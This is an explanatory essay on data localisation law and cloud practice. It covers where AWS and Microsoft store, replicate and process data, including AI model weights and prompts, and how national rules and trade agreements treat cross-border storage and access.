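# Data localisation in the cloud and limits on where AI model weights and training data are kept

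## Where a file is when it is stored in the cloud

Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. Many governments require this for some kind of data, such as health records, payment data or government files. More recently, the same idea has appeared in rules for artificial intelligence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send the core files of the most advanced AI models to other countries. The government dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but the idea of keeping such files in approved countries remains.

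Rules of both kinds assume that a digital file is in a particular place. Lawmakers who require a file to stay in a country may care about any of four things: where the copies are stored, where computers process the file (which may be somewhere else), where a person can be when they read it or change who else can read it, or whom a court or police force can compel to hand it over.

A paper file, its reader, the holder of its key and the court that can compel that person are usually all in the same country. If a folder is in a locked cabinet in Frankfurt, a clerk reads it there, and a German court can send a bailiff to whoever holds the key. In the cloud, meaning storage and computing that a customer rents over the internet, these are often in different countries. The same file can be in Germany judged by where it is stored, and in Virginia judged by who holds the key.

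### One file in Frankfurt

Suppose a German hospital keeps its patient register with Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS, Microsoft and Google are the best-known hyperscale providers, companies that run very large data centres in many countries. The hospital first chooses Frankfurt as its cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area.

According to the *Amazon S3 FAQs*, AWS's main storage service by default immediately keeps copies of a file in at least three "availability zones". Each zone is one or more data centres with its own power supply. The zones are within 100 km of each other but many kilometres apart, so that a fire in one doesn't destroy the file. The register is therefore stored in three places around Frankfurt from the start, and at this point no copy has left Germany.

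The hospital decides whether to keep copies further away. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon S3* describes a feature that automatically copies files to another region, and an administrator worried about losing the whole Frankfurt region at once might well switch it on. A complete copy of the register would then be stored in Ireland or Virginia, for example. AWS groups its regions into partitions, with the ordinary commercial regions in one and the Chinese regions in another, and AWS's *Partitions* explains that copying between regions works only inside a partition. The hospital could therefore use the feature to copy the register from Frankfurt to Virginia but not to Beijing. AWS also sells replication within a single region for customers who must keep their data in the country.

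Providers can also keep temporary copies of a file in caches close to the people who read it, so that it loads faster. Amazon's caching network has hundreds of small sites outside its regions, according to Codefinity, which sells programming courses. A hospital would have to set up this caching, and should not use it for a patient register. But copies of the pictures on the hospital's website may well be in Singapore.

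A provider administers its cloud through systems called the control plane, which are distinct from those that hold customers' content. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* separates the two by type of action. Creating, listing or deleting a storage folder is work for the control plane, while reading and writing the files in it is work for the "data plane". When a doctor opens the register, the data plane does that work in Frankfurt. The hospital decides which doctors may open it through a permissions system whose control plane, for every commercial region, is in northern Virginia, according to AWS's documentation. When an administrator in Frankfurt gives a new doctor access, the change goes to Virginia, so the list of who may read the register is kept in the United States. The system then sends read-only copies to all the regions in use, including Frankfurt, which can go on checking requests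 against its own copy if the link to Virginia breaks.

No two folders in AWS's storage system may have the same name, so creating or deleting one requires a check in Virginia, according to AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*. The folder's name is therefore sent there even if the folder is stored in another country. If a hospital outside the United States names a folder after a patient, it exports the patient's name.

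Names, permissions and settings of this sort are metadata, data about the data, and a cloud produces a great deal of it. Microsoft publishes an unusually frank list of what still leaves Europe under its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and a few neighbours such as Norway and Switzerland. Had the hospital put its register in a Microsoft region in Frankfurt, these are some of the things that Microsoft says could go abroad:

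- the title of a support request, and, if the first engineer cannot solve the problem, possibly its description and the steps that reproduce the fault
- user names and email addresses from the customer's directory
- security logs, with code numbers in place of names, which Microsoft pools mainly in the United States
- network traffic that happens to take a route outside Europe

Some of this is reasonable. If somebody logs in to one account from Frankfurt and ten minutes later from Jakarta, the account has probably been stolen, and only a company that compares logs from both places will notice. Microsoft adds that in rare cases security investigators may also transfer some of the customer's own content.

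The most awkward item on the list is remote access, which involves no copying. When automated tools cannot repair a fault, an engineer outside Europe may get permission to view data stored in Europe. The data stays on its disk, and nothing remains on the engineer's machine afterwards. Microsoft limits this access to specific tasks, and many customers can require their approval each time. European privacy law still counts such viewing as a transfer of data abroad, as Microsoft notes. The register can therefore be transferred to the engineer's country while it is still stored in Europe.

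The list also changes. Microsoft's *Change log* shows the boundary expanding from customers' content in January 2023 to include data from support cases in February 2025, and records new exceptions for AI features in January and April 2026. The boundary is European, so data can move from Frankfurt to Dublin without crossing it, and a hospital that had to keep everything in Germany could not rely on it.

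Encryption complicates this, mostly in the hospital's favour. An encrypted file is unreadable without the key, so where the key is kept can matter more than where the file is. If the hospital encrypts the register, keeps the only key in its own building and lets a copy go to Virginia, the register has left Germany by the test of storage, but nobody in Virginia can read it. AWS also offers keys that work in several regions, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS multi-Region capabilities*, so a file can stay in Frankfurt while a key that opens it also exists elsewhere. Encryption matters legally because AWS can hand over only what it is technically able to read, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on its European cloud. However, a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can do anything useful with it, so a key that never leaves the hospital protects an archive very well but a working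 database much less. To address this, AWS has a type of server designed so that its own staff cannot see what is running on it, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that design.

In January 2026 AWS launched a separate European Sovereign Cloud, whose first region is in Germany. According to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*, permissions, labels, settings and billing stay in the EU, and EU residents run the service. That such a product has buyers suggests that an ordinary Frankfurt region doesn't meet every customer's needs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud* finds that its only remaining tie to the United States is corporate ownership, but ownership is what counts when an American court orders a company to produce data it controls abroad.

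### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

People often confuse data residency, data localisation and data sovereignty. Data residency is the place where data is stored. Providers often promise a location in a contract even when no law requires it. Data localisation is a legal duty to store data in a particular place. Data sovereignty is a state's legal and practical power over data, wherever the data is stored.

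ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, describes data sovereignty as the principle that the law of the country where data is stored governs that data. ISACA's own example shows that this definition is too narrow. Swiss medical data in a Frankfurt data centre is still subject to Swiss health privacy law, so both Switzerland and Germany have a claim on it, even though it is stored only in Germany.

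Data can have residency in a country without being subject to localisation. Suppose a hospital stores its register in Frankfurt because its patients prefer that, and no law restricts where the register is kept. The register has German residency, but the hospital may move it to Ireland at any time.

Suppose parliament passes a local-copy rule, which requires one copy of the data to be in Germany but allows copies elsewhere. The hospital can keep its copy of the register in Frankfurt, turn on replication to Virginia and still comply, even though a complete copy is then in the United States. Under an exclusive-storage rule, which forbids any copy outside the country, turning on replication would be an offence, and the hospital could easily commit it by accident. The data would then be abroad despite the rule.

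Suppose instead that the hospital obeys the exclusive-storage rule and keeps every copy of the register in Frankfurt. Residency and localisation both hold, but Germany still does not have sole power over the data. An engineer on another continent may be able to open the register, and a foreign court may be able to order the provider's parent company to produce it.

A state can also keep its power over data that it has sent abroad. Estonia keeps a backup of critical state data on servers in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. Just before the Russian invasion of February 2022, Ukraine moved its tax, banking, education and property records to the cloud to protect them from physical destruction. *Cloud Computing in Support of Privacy and Security* (2024) cites both cases and argues against localisation. Its publisher, CIPL, is a think tank funded partly by technology users and providers,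 but one can discount the argument and still use the cases. A rule that all state data must stay on Ukrainian soil would have weakened Ukraine's hold on its own records. The arrangement still depends on the host, which can't read a well-encrypted backup but can always shut down the servers.

### Weights, training data and the use of a model

An AI model is also, for the most part, a file. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes how developers make one. They first design a series of mathematical operations that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output is meaningless until they train the model by feeding it large amounts of data, measuring how good its outputs are, and adjusting millions of numbers inside it until the outputs improve. Those numbers are the model weights. The design and the code around them are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct,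 so most of the value lies in the weights. Someone who has the weights, the code and enough suitable chips can run the model.

A model's training corpus, the data developers train it on, is also a set of files, separate from the model's weights. After training, the model runs without the corpus.

Large models have between billions and trillions of weights, each a byte or two in size, so the weights take up roughly gigabytes to a few terabytes. A training corpus of ten trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, takes up tens of terabytes, and images and video can push a corpus into petabytes (thousands of terabytes). A typical question and its answer take up a few kilobytes. AWS accepts single files of up to 50 terabytes, so a model with a trillion weights would fit in the hospital's storage folder as one file, next to the patient register. Everything above about regions, replication,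 keys and engineers also applies to the model.

Customers can use a model without having a copy of its weights. Running a trained model on a new input is called inference, and most customers do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a request to somebody else's computers and get an answer back. The weights stay on those computers. This is how developers sell the use of closed-weight models, whose weights they keep private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so customers can have the file as well.

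The hospital now wants a model to summarise patient records, so the records and the model's weights must be brought together somewhere. Providers treat this location separately from storage, and the options for each differ. Anthropic's *Data residency* page, as of November 2026, describes one setting for where the model runs and another for where data is stored. The model can run anywhere or, for 10% more, only in the United States, while storage is available only in the United States. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten places where eligible organisations can store data, including Europe, but only three for inference (Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates). The inference commitment covers only the specialised chips that run the model, so the text of an uploaded PDF may be extracted elsewhere.

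Cloud companies that host other firms' models may process data in a different region from the one where they store it. Under AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a request from Frankfurt may run in another European region, such as Paris, while the stored data stays in Frankfurt. But if AWS keeps the request to check for abuse, it keeps it in the region where the model ran. A version that may send requests to commercial regions anywhere in the world costs about 10% less. According to Microsoft, a hospital that uses Anthropic's models through Microsoft's AI services has its data stored in Europe but processed in the United States, so a patient told only that the data is stored in the EU would not learn where it is processed.

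A model can run only where its weights are, so if a request can go to Frankfurt or Paris, both must have a copy of the weights. Developers have reason to keep copies abroad to serve foreign customers well, and the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers may need to do so. A cloud provider may hold these copies instead of the developer. On its service for hosted models, AWS puts each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS re:Post's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

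If a rule kept the weights in the United States, the hospital could therefore still use the model, but it would have to send patient records there. If German law also barred the records from leaving Germany, the hospital could not use the model, even though it could easily comply with either rule alone.

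## What data-localisation laws require and why

A law that barred patient records from leaving Germany would be a strict form of data localisation. Many governments require much less, and a few require only that their officials can get data when they need it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares economic policies, ranks these laws by strictness. Its classification, in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), counts only explicit requirements to store or process data inside a country. It sorts these into three categories and adds a category zero for laws that require access to data but don't specify where it is kept.

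| OECD category | What the law requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Companies may store data anywhere if officials can get it | Danish business accounts since 2015 |
| 1 | One copy stays in the country, and other copies may go abroad | British company accounts |
| 2 | Data stays in the country unless a transfer meets conditions set out in the law | Australian electronic health records |
| 3 | Data stays in the country, and transfers need special permission or are illegal | Indian payment data |

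Category 1 contains rules that require a copy of the data to be kept in the country, and category 3 contains rules that require the data to be stored only there, though permits occasionally allow exceptions. Category 2 is a mixture. For example, Australian health records stay in Australia by default, but patients can open theirs while travelling abroad if they need to.

The distinction between local-copy rules and exclusive-storage rules matters more than the finer ones. A local-copy rule requires a company to keep a copy of the data in the country, which an inspector can ask to see. An exclusive-storage rule forbids copies anywhere else, and compliance is harder to verify because an inspector cannot search everywhere. A company can usually fix a breach of a local-copy rule by making a copy. If data has gone abroad in breach of an exclusive-storage rule, bringing it back may achieve nothing,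 because someone may have kept another copy.

### How many such laws there are

By early 2023, Del Giovane and colleagues had found 96 measures in force and four in draft, across 40 countries. The OECD's summary of the paper describes all 100 as in place. Nearly half dated from after 2015. More than two-thirds were of the strictest kind, which requires local storage and bans transfer. This kind made up 91% of the measures outside the OECD, compared with 35% of those inside it. OECD members mostly required a local copy of the data, often for routine records such as company accounts.

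Other counts differ because they use different definitions of localisation. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that campaigns against these laws, had already counted 144 restrictions in 62 countries two years earlier, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. Its count includes rules that push companies towards local storage without requiring it. Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler (2025), in *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices*, count each type of restriction separately. In the laws of 146 countries as of 2023, they found 106 bans on transfer or requirements to process data locally, 44 local-copy rules, 18 requirements to use or build particular facilities in the country, and 141 regimes that allow transfers only on conditions. China had 18 restrictions across these four types.

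More recent counts are narrower. Cullen International (2025), a firm that tracks regulation, reported in October that eight of the 14 jurisdictions it studied required companies to store at least some personal data locally. CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in Asia the Pacific* (2025), published the same month by the technology industry's lobby group, lists 56 localisation duties and cloud restrictions in Asia and the Pacific. According to Geist's *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026), the US government's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers names more than 30 countries that restrict cross-border data. References to cloud computing and localisation in that report rose by about half in a year. Some of the rise reflects new laws and plans, such as Bolivia's order that public bodies store non-public data in the country by 2030, but some may reflect closer American attention.

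### Russia, China, India and Vietnam

Russia passed Law 242-FZ in July 2014, and companies had to comply from 1 September 2015, according to Hunton's *Deadline for Compliance with Russian Localization Law Set for September 1, 2015*. The original law was a local-copy rule. A company that collected Russian citizens' personal data had to record and store it in databases in Russia, after which it could also keep the data abroad. B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025) reports that lawyers accepted this without question.

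An amendment that took effect on 1 July 2025 turned the duty into a prohibition on using databases outside Russia to record or store Russians' personal data when collecting it. B1, a consulting firm, could not tell whether companies could still legally copy the data abroad afterwards. Denuo's *Tougher personal data localisation requirements from 1 July 2025* (2025) describes lawyers' conflicting readings, which range from an almost complete ban on transfers to no effect on them at all. The law firm ALRUD takes the milder view in its *TMT Legal Digest* that companies may still send data abroad once they have stored it in Russia, though a court would have to decide when "collection" ends.

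Later practice supports the milder view. *Cross-border transfer of personal data in Russia* (Kurbanov and Mikheeva, 2026) describes a working system in which a company notifies the regulator, Roskomnadzor, before sending data abroad. If the destination country is on an approved list, the company may send the data at once. Otherwise, it must wait ten business days and may proceed if the regulator doesn't object. This system would make little sense if foreign copies were illegal. Russia therefore still has something close to a local-copy rule, under which data must be stored in Russia before it goes abroad and the regulator can refuse the transfer.

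Even so, *Data and Digital Trade Law* (Maciel, 2026) gives the Russian law as an example of the strictest category. Any figure for the share of laws in that category depends heavily on such judgements.

China's rules are harder to classify. Under three laws, on cybersecurity (2017), data security (2021) and personal information (2021), operators of "critical information infrastructure" must store personal information and "important data" in China. If they need to send it abroad, they must first pass a security assessment. Rules from 2022 extended the assessment to other companies, including any that handled the personal data of a million people or had sent the data of 100,000 abroad in the previous year. The regulator could also demand an assessment in situations the rules did not define. Like European privacy law, the 2022 rules count viewing data from abroad as a transfer. On paper this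 is a conditional regime, but Del Giovane and colleagues put the cybersecurity law in category 3 because "important data" is so vague that a company cannot know in advance what it may send.

India's central bank is strict about where payment data is stored but much more relaxed about where it is processed. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (April 2018) gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India, including customers' names, account details and passwords. The bank's later answers to common questions, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*, allow companies to process payments abroad if they bring the data back and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. If one side of a payment is foreign, companies may also keep a copy of the Indian part abroad.

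India's payment-data directive allows an Indian shopper's payment details to stay on a server abroad, such as in Singapore, for most of a day. Limiting how long a foreign copy can exist prevents a permanent archive from building up abroad, but it offers little protection against anyone who can copy the data while it is there.

Vietnam's 2022 cybersecurity decree required domestic companies to store certain user data in Vietnam but did not forbid copies abroad, which made it a local-copy rule. The American complaint that Geist reports is instead about Vietnam's wider definition of telecommunications, which now covers data centres and cloud computing. Foreign providers of these services therefore have notification, privacy and cybersecurity duties there.

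### The European Union's limits on transfer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies store personal data outside Europe if they meet its conditions for transferring it. They may send the data to a country whose privacy law the EU has judged adequate, or use safeguards such as standard contract terms. For non-personal data, EU law forbids member states from restricting storage elsewhere in the EU.

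But meeting the conditions costs money, and a court can close a transfer route that companies rely on, as the Schrems II judgment did in 2020 with a route to the United States, so many companies find it easier to keep the data in Europe. Maciel gives the example of Ireland, where large technology firms built data centres partly because of the limits on transfer and partly because of Irish corporate tax. A firm will build in Europe to keep hundreds of millions of customers, but it might leave a small country that set the same conditions.

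GDPR can therefore result in data residency without legally requiring localisation. Many of the 141 conditional regimes that Ferracane and colleagues counted resemble it, so any worldwide total depends heavily on whether such rules are classed as localisation.

### What governments want from localisation

Governments give several reasons for these laws, but Del Giovane and colleagues warn that the stated reason may not be the real one. One check is to ask which kind of location the stated purpose depends on and whether a local copy would be enough.

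**Access for supervisors and police.** A bank supervisor who wants to inspect accounts needs someone whom a local court can compel to produce a readable copy. A local copy serves this purpose well if the decryption key is also within reach, but it may not be necessary. Denmark used to require companies to keep their books in the country. Since 2015 it has let them keep their books abroad if they can produce them in Denmark at any time and keep any necessary passwords there. Brazil lets banks use foreign clouds if its central bank has an agreement to exchange information with the foreign supervisor.

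India's central bank justified its directive by the need for "unfettered supervisory access". A complete copy in India would provide that access even if another copy remained in Singapore, so the ban on foreign copies needs some other justification. Companies might neglect a copy they kept only for inspectors, but the bank could deal with that by auditing it.

Governments can also use access to data for censorship, as Maciel notes. The Russian government presented its law as a way to give citizens more control over their data and as a security measure during the Ukrainian crisis, according to a note by the law firm Cooley. The law did little for either aim because it let companies send copies abroad after storing the data in Russia, but it did ensure that Russian officials could demand the local copy.

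Some data-localisation laws are meant to protect data from foreign surveillance. Requiring a local copy does not achieve this, because a foreign agency can still read the copy held abroad. An exclusive-storage rule removes the copies abroad, but an engineer can still log in from another country, and a foreign court can still compel the provider to hand over the data. Protection therefore depends on all four senses of location at once.

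Some governments regulate, or propose to regulate, who runs the cloud as well as where it is. Geist describes two examples. A Canadian proposal would require government data to be stored and processed only in Canada, by providers that no foreign law can force to hand it over without Canada's written consent. The proposal responds to the US CLOUD Act, which applies to data that American providers hold abroad. France's certificate for clouds that handle sensitive government data requires at least 61% EU ownership and immunity from non-EU law.

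**Industrial policy.** Governments also hope that keeping data local will create local industry. For this goal, where data is processed matters more than where it is stored, and ownership probably matters more than either. A local-copy rule creates some demand for disks, buildings and electricity, but data centres employ few highly skilled people. Maciel argues that most of the profit goes to whoever owns the platforms, algorithms and intellectual property, so Indonesia would get little of it from a data centre that Amazon built in Jakarta. According to research Maciel cites, localisation may raise domestic firms' revenue but reduce customers' choice and the quality of service. Brazil has instead tried to attract data centres with tax breaks and renewable energy, though these too may bring in large foreign companies rather than build up Brazilian firms.

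**Security** covers two conflicting aims, keeping data secret and keeping it available. A rule that forbids extra copies can help with secrecy because each copy could be stolen, but a disk's location doesn't protect it from a thief who gets in over the network. A local copy helps with availability if a foreign provider fails or a foreign government cuts the country off. A ban on foreign copies makes availability worse because one earthquake or missile can destroy all the data, which is why Ukraine moved its records abroad.

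Payment companies told the OECD that localisation also hampers fraud detection, because their software spots fraud by comparing transactions from many countries. A finance-industry study cited by Del Giovane and colleagues estimates a possible 50% loss to fraud modelling when laws both require local storage and prohibit sharing. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, but it is plausible that losing access to other countries' transactions makes fraud harder to detect.

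Of these purposes, only preventing foreigners from accessing data gives a government much reason to forbid copies abroad. A local copy is enough for supervisors, and a government that fears losing its data should want more copies.

### The argument over its merits

*Data Nationalism* (2015), by the legal scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê, is the best-known academic criticism of localisation. They argue that keeping data at home doesn't stop foreign spies, burdens local businesses that depend on foreign services, and makes it easier for governments to watch their own citizens. Their definition of localisation, which Del Giovane and colleagues quote, covers any measure that specifically hampers transfers across borders, including a requirement to ask people for consent and even a tax on exporting data. Their argument is persuasive about the Russian law but much less so about a consent rule,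 which gives people a say over their data without giving the state any new access to it.

Economists and industry groups also point to the cost of data localisation. ITIF finds that restrictions on data reduce trade and productivity and raise prices in industries that rely on data. The OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) surveyed businesses in 2022 and received 85 full responses from 32 countries. On average, the businesses expected a rule requiring a local copy of data to raise their data-management costs by about 16%, and a rule requiring data to be stored only locally to raise them by about 55%.

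Most of the second figure, 55%, seems to come from one assumption. Of the firms that answered, 8% said a strict rule would end their international operations, and the researchers entered a cost increase of 500% for these firms, which contributes 40 percentage points (8% of 500%). The survey does support the more modest conclusion that businesses find exclusive local storage considerably worse than keeping a local copy, and that a few would stop operating internationally. About 70% also doubted or were unsure that local storage helps privacy, security or innovation, but they pay for that storage, which may have influenced their answers.

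Defenders of localisation mostly argue from self-determination. Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects that American officials treat every restriction as protectionism. In their report, they list Canada's plan alongside Turkey's ban on cloud services in public institutions, and never mention that the CLOUD Act prompted many of the measures they criticise. Maciel describes a related argument from poorer countries. Three American companies receive 65% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, and some scholars see it as a new colonialism when foreign firms collect a population's data and keep the profits. On this view, a country may reasonably restrict data flows to some degree, for instance by sharing data only on terms that help its own development.

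This is a good argument for having power over data, but a weaker one for controlling where it is stored. Maciel accepts that a domestic data centre doesn't by itself bring legal control or a share of the profits, and that a government that wants the profits also needs competition and industrial policy. Chander and Lê's critics can accept that storage rules are a crude tool and still argue that poorer countries have few others.

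### Trade agreements that forbid localisation

By November 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries prohibited localisation as a condition of doing business. By September 2025, 44 of the 477 agreements in a University of Lucerne database had rules on localisation, according to Maciel. The usual clause bars a party from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for conducting business there. The clause doesn't mention copies, but a company that must keep a copy in the country needs a computer there to hold it, so on its face the clause covers local-copy rules as well as exclusive-storage ones.

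How much such a clause forbids depends on its exceptions:

- The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has none in the clause itself, so a government must rely on the general exceptions in WTO law.
- The Trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP allows localisation for a legitimate public policy objective, if the measure isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection and restricts no more than the objective requires.
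- The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), whose members include China, has a security exception that each government judges for itself.

The general WTO exceptions are hard to use. A government must show that its measure serves one of the listed aims and is necessary for it, and that it isn't applying the measure arbitrarily or as a disguised restriction on trade. Governments often prove necessity but fail the last test. Under the CPTPP's wording, a government that wanted only to give its supervisors access to data would struggle to defend a rule that the data be stored only within the country, since a local copy would give them that access. Under RCEP, it could call the rule a security measure, and its partners would have little ground to object.

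The United States led the push for these clauses, but its support for binding commitments has weakened as it has come to see data as part of its rivalry with China. A 2024 executive order restricts the transfer of Americans' bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern". American negotiators still press other governments to drop their localisation rules. El Salvador, for example, required companies to store credit histories on site until 2025, when it changed the law to allow cloud storage after trade talks with the United States.

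## How data or access crosses borders despite in-country storage

Most localisation laws regulate where a company stores data. A company can obey such a law while people in other countries read the data, or while names, logs and spare copies go abroad. This happens in five main ways. Engineers can maintain the system from another country. The provider can gather names, settings and logs in one place, copy or process data in other regions, or include exceptions in its contract. The customer can also keep a second copy abroad if the law requires only that a copy stay in the country.

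Data and access mostly cross borders because providers design their clouds that way, not because anyone is evading the law, and providers publish most of the details. Whether a particular transfer is illegal depends on how the law defines storage, transfer and the data it protects. If a transfer is illegal, the customer may well be the offender. AWS, for example, makes customers responsible for ensuring that their use of its services complies with the law.

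### Support from abroad

An engineer repairing a database in Frankfurt from another country can view the data across the border and perhaps change it. Microsoft requires engineers who open customers' content to use stripped-down workstations with little internet access and no way to attach a removable drive. For some support cases, they use a virtual desktop, a computer they operate remotely, which may be outside Europe. Microsoft acknowledges that it then temporarily processes support data abroad.

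AWS forbids its staff to open customers' data remotely for any purpose, including maintenance, unless the customer asks for it, AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse, or the law requires it. The exception for fraud and abuse is probably the loosest, since AWS will usually decide what looks like abuse.

A law that only requires storage in the country doesn't forbid people abroad from viewing the data. European and Chinese rules that count such viewing as a transfer still allow it on conditions, though Ireland's regulator fined TikTok in 2025 over access by staff in China. Bank supervisors can still inspect data stored in the country, but the storage requirement is much less useful to a government that wanted to stop foreigners from reading the data.

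The US government faced the problem of access from abroad with its own military data, even though its rules covered who could access data as well as where it was stored. Only US citizens with security clearances may access the Defense Department's most sensitive data. Since 2011, cloud companies selling to the government have had to explain how they would vet staff who work with federal data. In July 2025 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's systems. Americans with clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervised the engineers' work.

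The escorts were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage, but ProPublica found that they often lacked the technical expertise to police the engineers' work. An escort who doesn't understand a command can't tell whether it repairs a fault or opens a back door.

It is unclear whether Microsoft broke any rule. According to ProPublica, Microsoft devised the escorts to satisfy officials worried about its foreign staff, given the department's citizenship requirements. Microsoft says it told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan ProPublica obtained mentions neither the company's operations in China nor foreign engineers, and Pentagon officials did not notice the practice through three administrations. If officials relied on the plan, they approved the system without knowing who would maintain it.

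Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems within days of ProPublica's report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access those systems. In August he publicly warned the company and announced an audit. The department then barred all its technology suppliers from using staff based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

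That ban is narrower than Hegseth's statement because it covers only engineers based in China, not those in third countries. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work, or whether it would keep using escorts. It did confirm that it had used a similar arrangement in a separate cloud for other government agencies.

### Names, settings and logs

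Cloud software constantly sends its maker data on how it is running (telemetry), and residency promises often do not cover this data. Microsoft may send security data to any of its regions worldwide, because its analysts work around the clock by handing work from one time zone to the next. It also pools some user and support-case identifiers globally to count how many people a failure affected, check licences and calculate bills.

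The control plane, the system for setting up and managing cloud services, can spread data even more widely. Microsoft originally designed Azure's control plane, Azure Resource Manager, to distribute everything it stored across all of Azure, according to Microsoft's *Services temporarily excluded from the EU Data Boundary*. This made the system faster and more reliable, but Microsoft later had to rebuild it for European customers. In August 2025, Microsoft still warned that details customers had entered about their resources might be stored in any of its public regions.

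Privacy law causes one of these transfers. If a former employee asks the hospital to delete their data and the hospital agrees, Microsoft has to process an identifier for that person worldwide to find and delete whatever its systems hold on them.

Whether such flows are legal depends on which data the law protects. Staff email addresses are personal data, so copying them abroad would breach an exclusive-storage rule for personal data, but not one that covered only patient records. These flows expose less than remote support does, because someone reading a log full of code numbers would learn little about any patient. They can still learn when an organisation's staff log in and from where, which might interest a foreign intelligence agency more if the organisation is a ministry than if it is a hospital.

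### Copies and services in other regions

Microsoft's standard terms commit it to keeping spare copies of data in a different place from the main equipment, so that it can recover the data after a disaster. A 2024 version of its *Privacy & Security Terms* withdraws that commitment for two families of business software in the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. One plausible reason is that a provider may have only one suitable site in a smaller market, so a spare copy would have to go abroad. Customers who insist on keeping all their data in such a country may get weaker protection against fire or flood.

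Some services also have to move data in order to function. AWS lists 13 of them. Most are obvious, such as a text-messaging service, which must deliver messages wherever the recipient is. A less obvious one is Amazon Cognito, which handles logins for apps and sends its emails through another region if AWS's email service isn't available in the customer's own.

AWS lists another 18 services that may transfer customers' data so that AWS can improve the service, unless the customer opts out. If the hospital's doctors dictate their notes into Amazon Transcribe, for example, AWS may store that content in another region and use it to develop the service. The clause that allows this doesn't apply to Amazon Transcribe Medical.

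If German law required the dictation to be stored only in Germany and AWS moved it elsewhere, the hospital would have broken the law because nobody had changed a setting, even though AWS would have kept to its contract.

### AI services that send prompts elsewhere

AI has made processing in other regions much more common, because the chips that run models are in short supply and providers want to use whichever are free. When demand peaks, Microsoft may process prompts to Copilot, its AI assistant, in the United States, Canada or Australia, even if the customer is in the EU or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA, which includes Norway and Switzerland). Microsoft calls this flex routing. Stored content stays in Europe, except for some data in which code numbers replace names.

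Flex routing is on by default for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026. According to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, Microsoft would start enabling it for EU and EFTA customers on 17 April. An administrator can turn it off, which keeps prompts inside the EU Data Boundary even at peak times. GDPR allows transfers with safeguards, so flex routing does not necessarily breach it, though TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* warns that it might put businesses in breach. A hospital that had told patients it processed their data only in Europe could also break that promise without anyone there having decided to send data elsewhere.

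Microsoft has repeatedly changed its arrangements for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic is a subprocessor, a company Microsoft hires to handle customers' data on its behalf. In mid-2026 Microsoft excluded these models from the EU Data Boundary and from its promises to process data within a single country, and left them off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, promised that Microsoft would process prompts to these models inside the boundary by the end of the year, and said the models were off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn them on by default on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them, so an administrator who read only the first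 announcement and did nothing could find them switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, gives the same date for the UK, which is outside the boundary.

Microsoft has begun to offer in-country processing of Copilot prompts for customers who need it. Hyde's *Microsoft expands data sovereignty controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot to 15 countries* lists Australia, India, Japan and the UK for 2025 and 11 more countries, including Germany, for 2026.

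Web search can send data across borders even when the data is stored in-country. Microsoft warns in its terms that if a customer lets an AI application on Azure search the web with Bing, customer data "will flow outside Customer's compliance and Geo boundary".

AWS generally leaves the choice of routing to the customer, though its terms are broad. ConductAtlas' *Cross-Region Inference Content Processing*, from a service that tracks changes in contracts, quotes a clause that lets AI services built on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for hosted models, run a model in "the optimal AWS Region". What happens to a prompt depends on the service and the option:

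- AWS tells Swiss customers that, with geographic routing, the other region holds prompts and answers only in memory, though the exception for abuse checks still applies.
- With global routing, AWS may use regions that the customer never enabled.
- A feature that answers questions from a customer's databases has no geographic option in some regions, including Mumbai and Seoul. According to AWS's *Cross-region inference for knowledge bases with structured data store*, requests from there may run outside the local geography.

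An Indian company could therefore keep its database in Mumbai while AWS processed questions and answers about it abroad. AWS logs each of these requests in the customer's region, so the company could find out afterwards. Customers can also block regions they don't want to use, but AWS warns that blocking any region on a routing list stops that kind of routing from working properly.

A law that requires only storage in the country would probably allow prompts to be sent to a model abroad, since the database never moves, but a law that also restricts processing or transfer might not. A prompt may spend only seconds abroad, but it often contains the most sensitive data. For example, a hospital that wants a patient's record summarised has to send the text of the record.

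### What the contract permits

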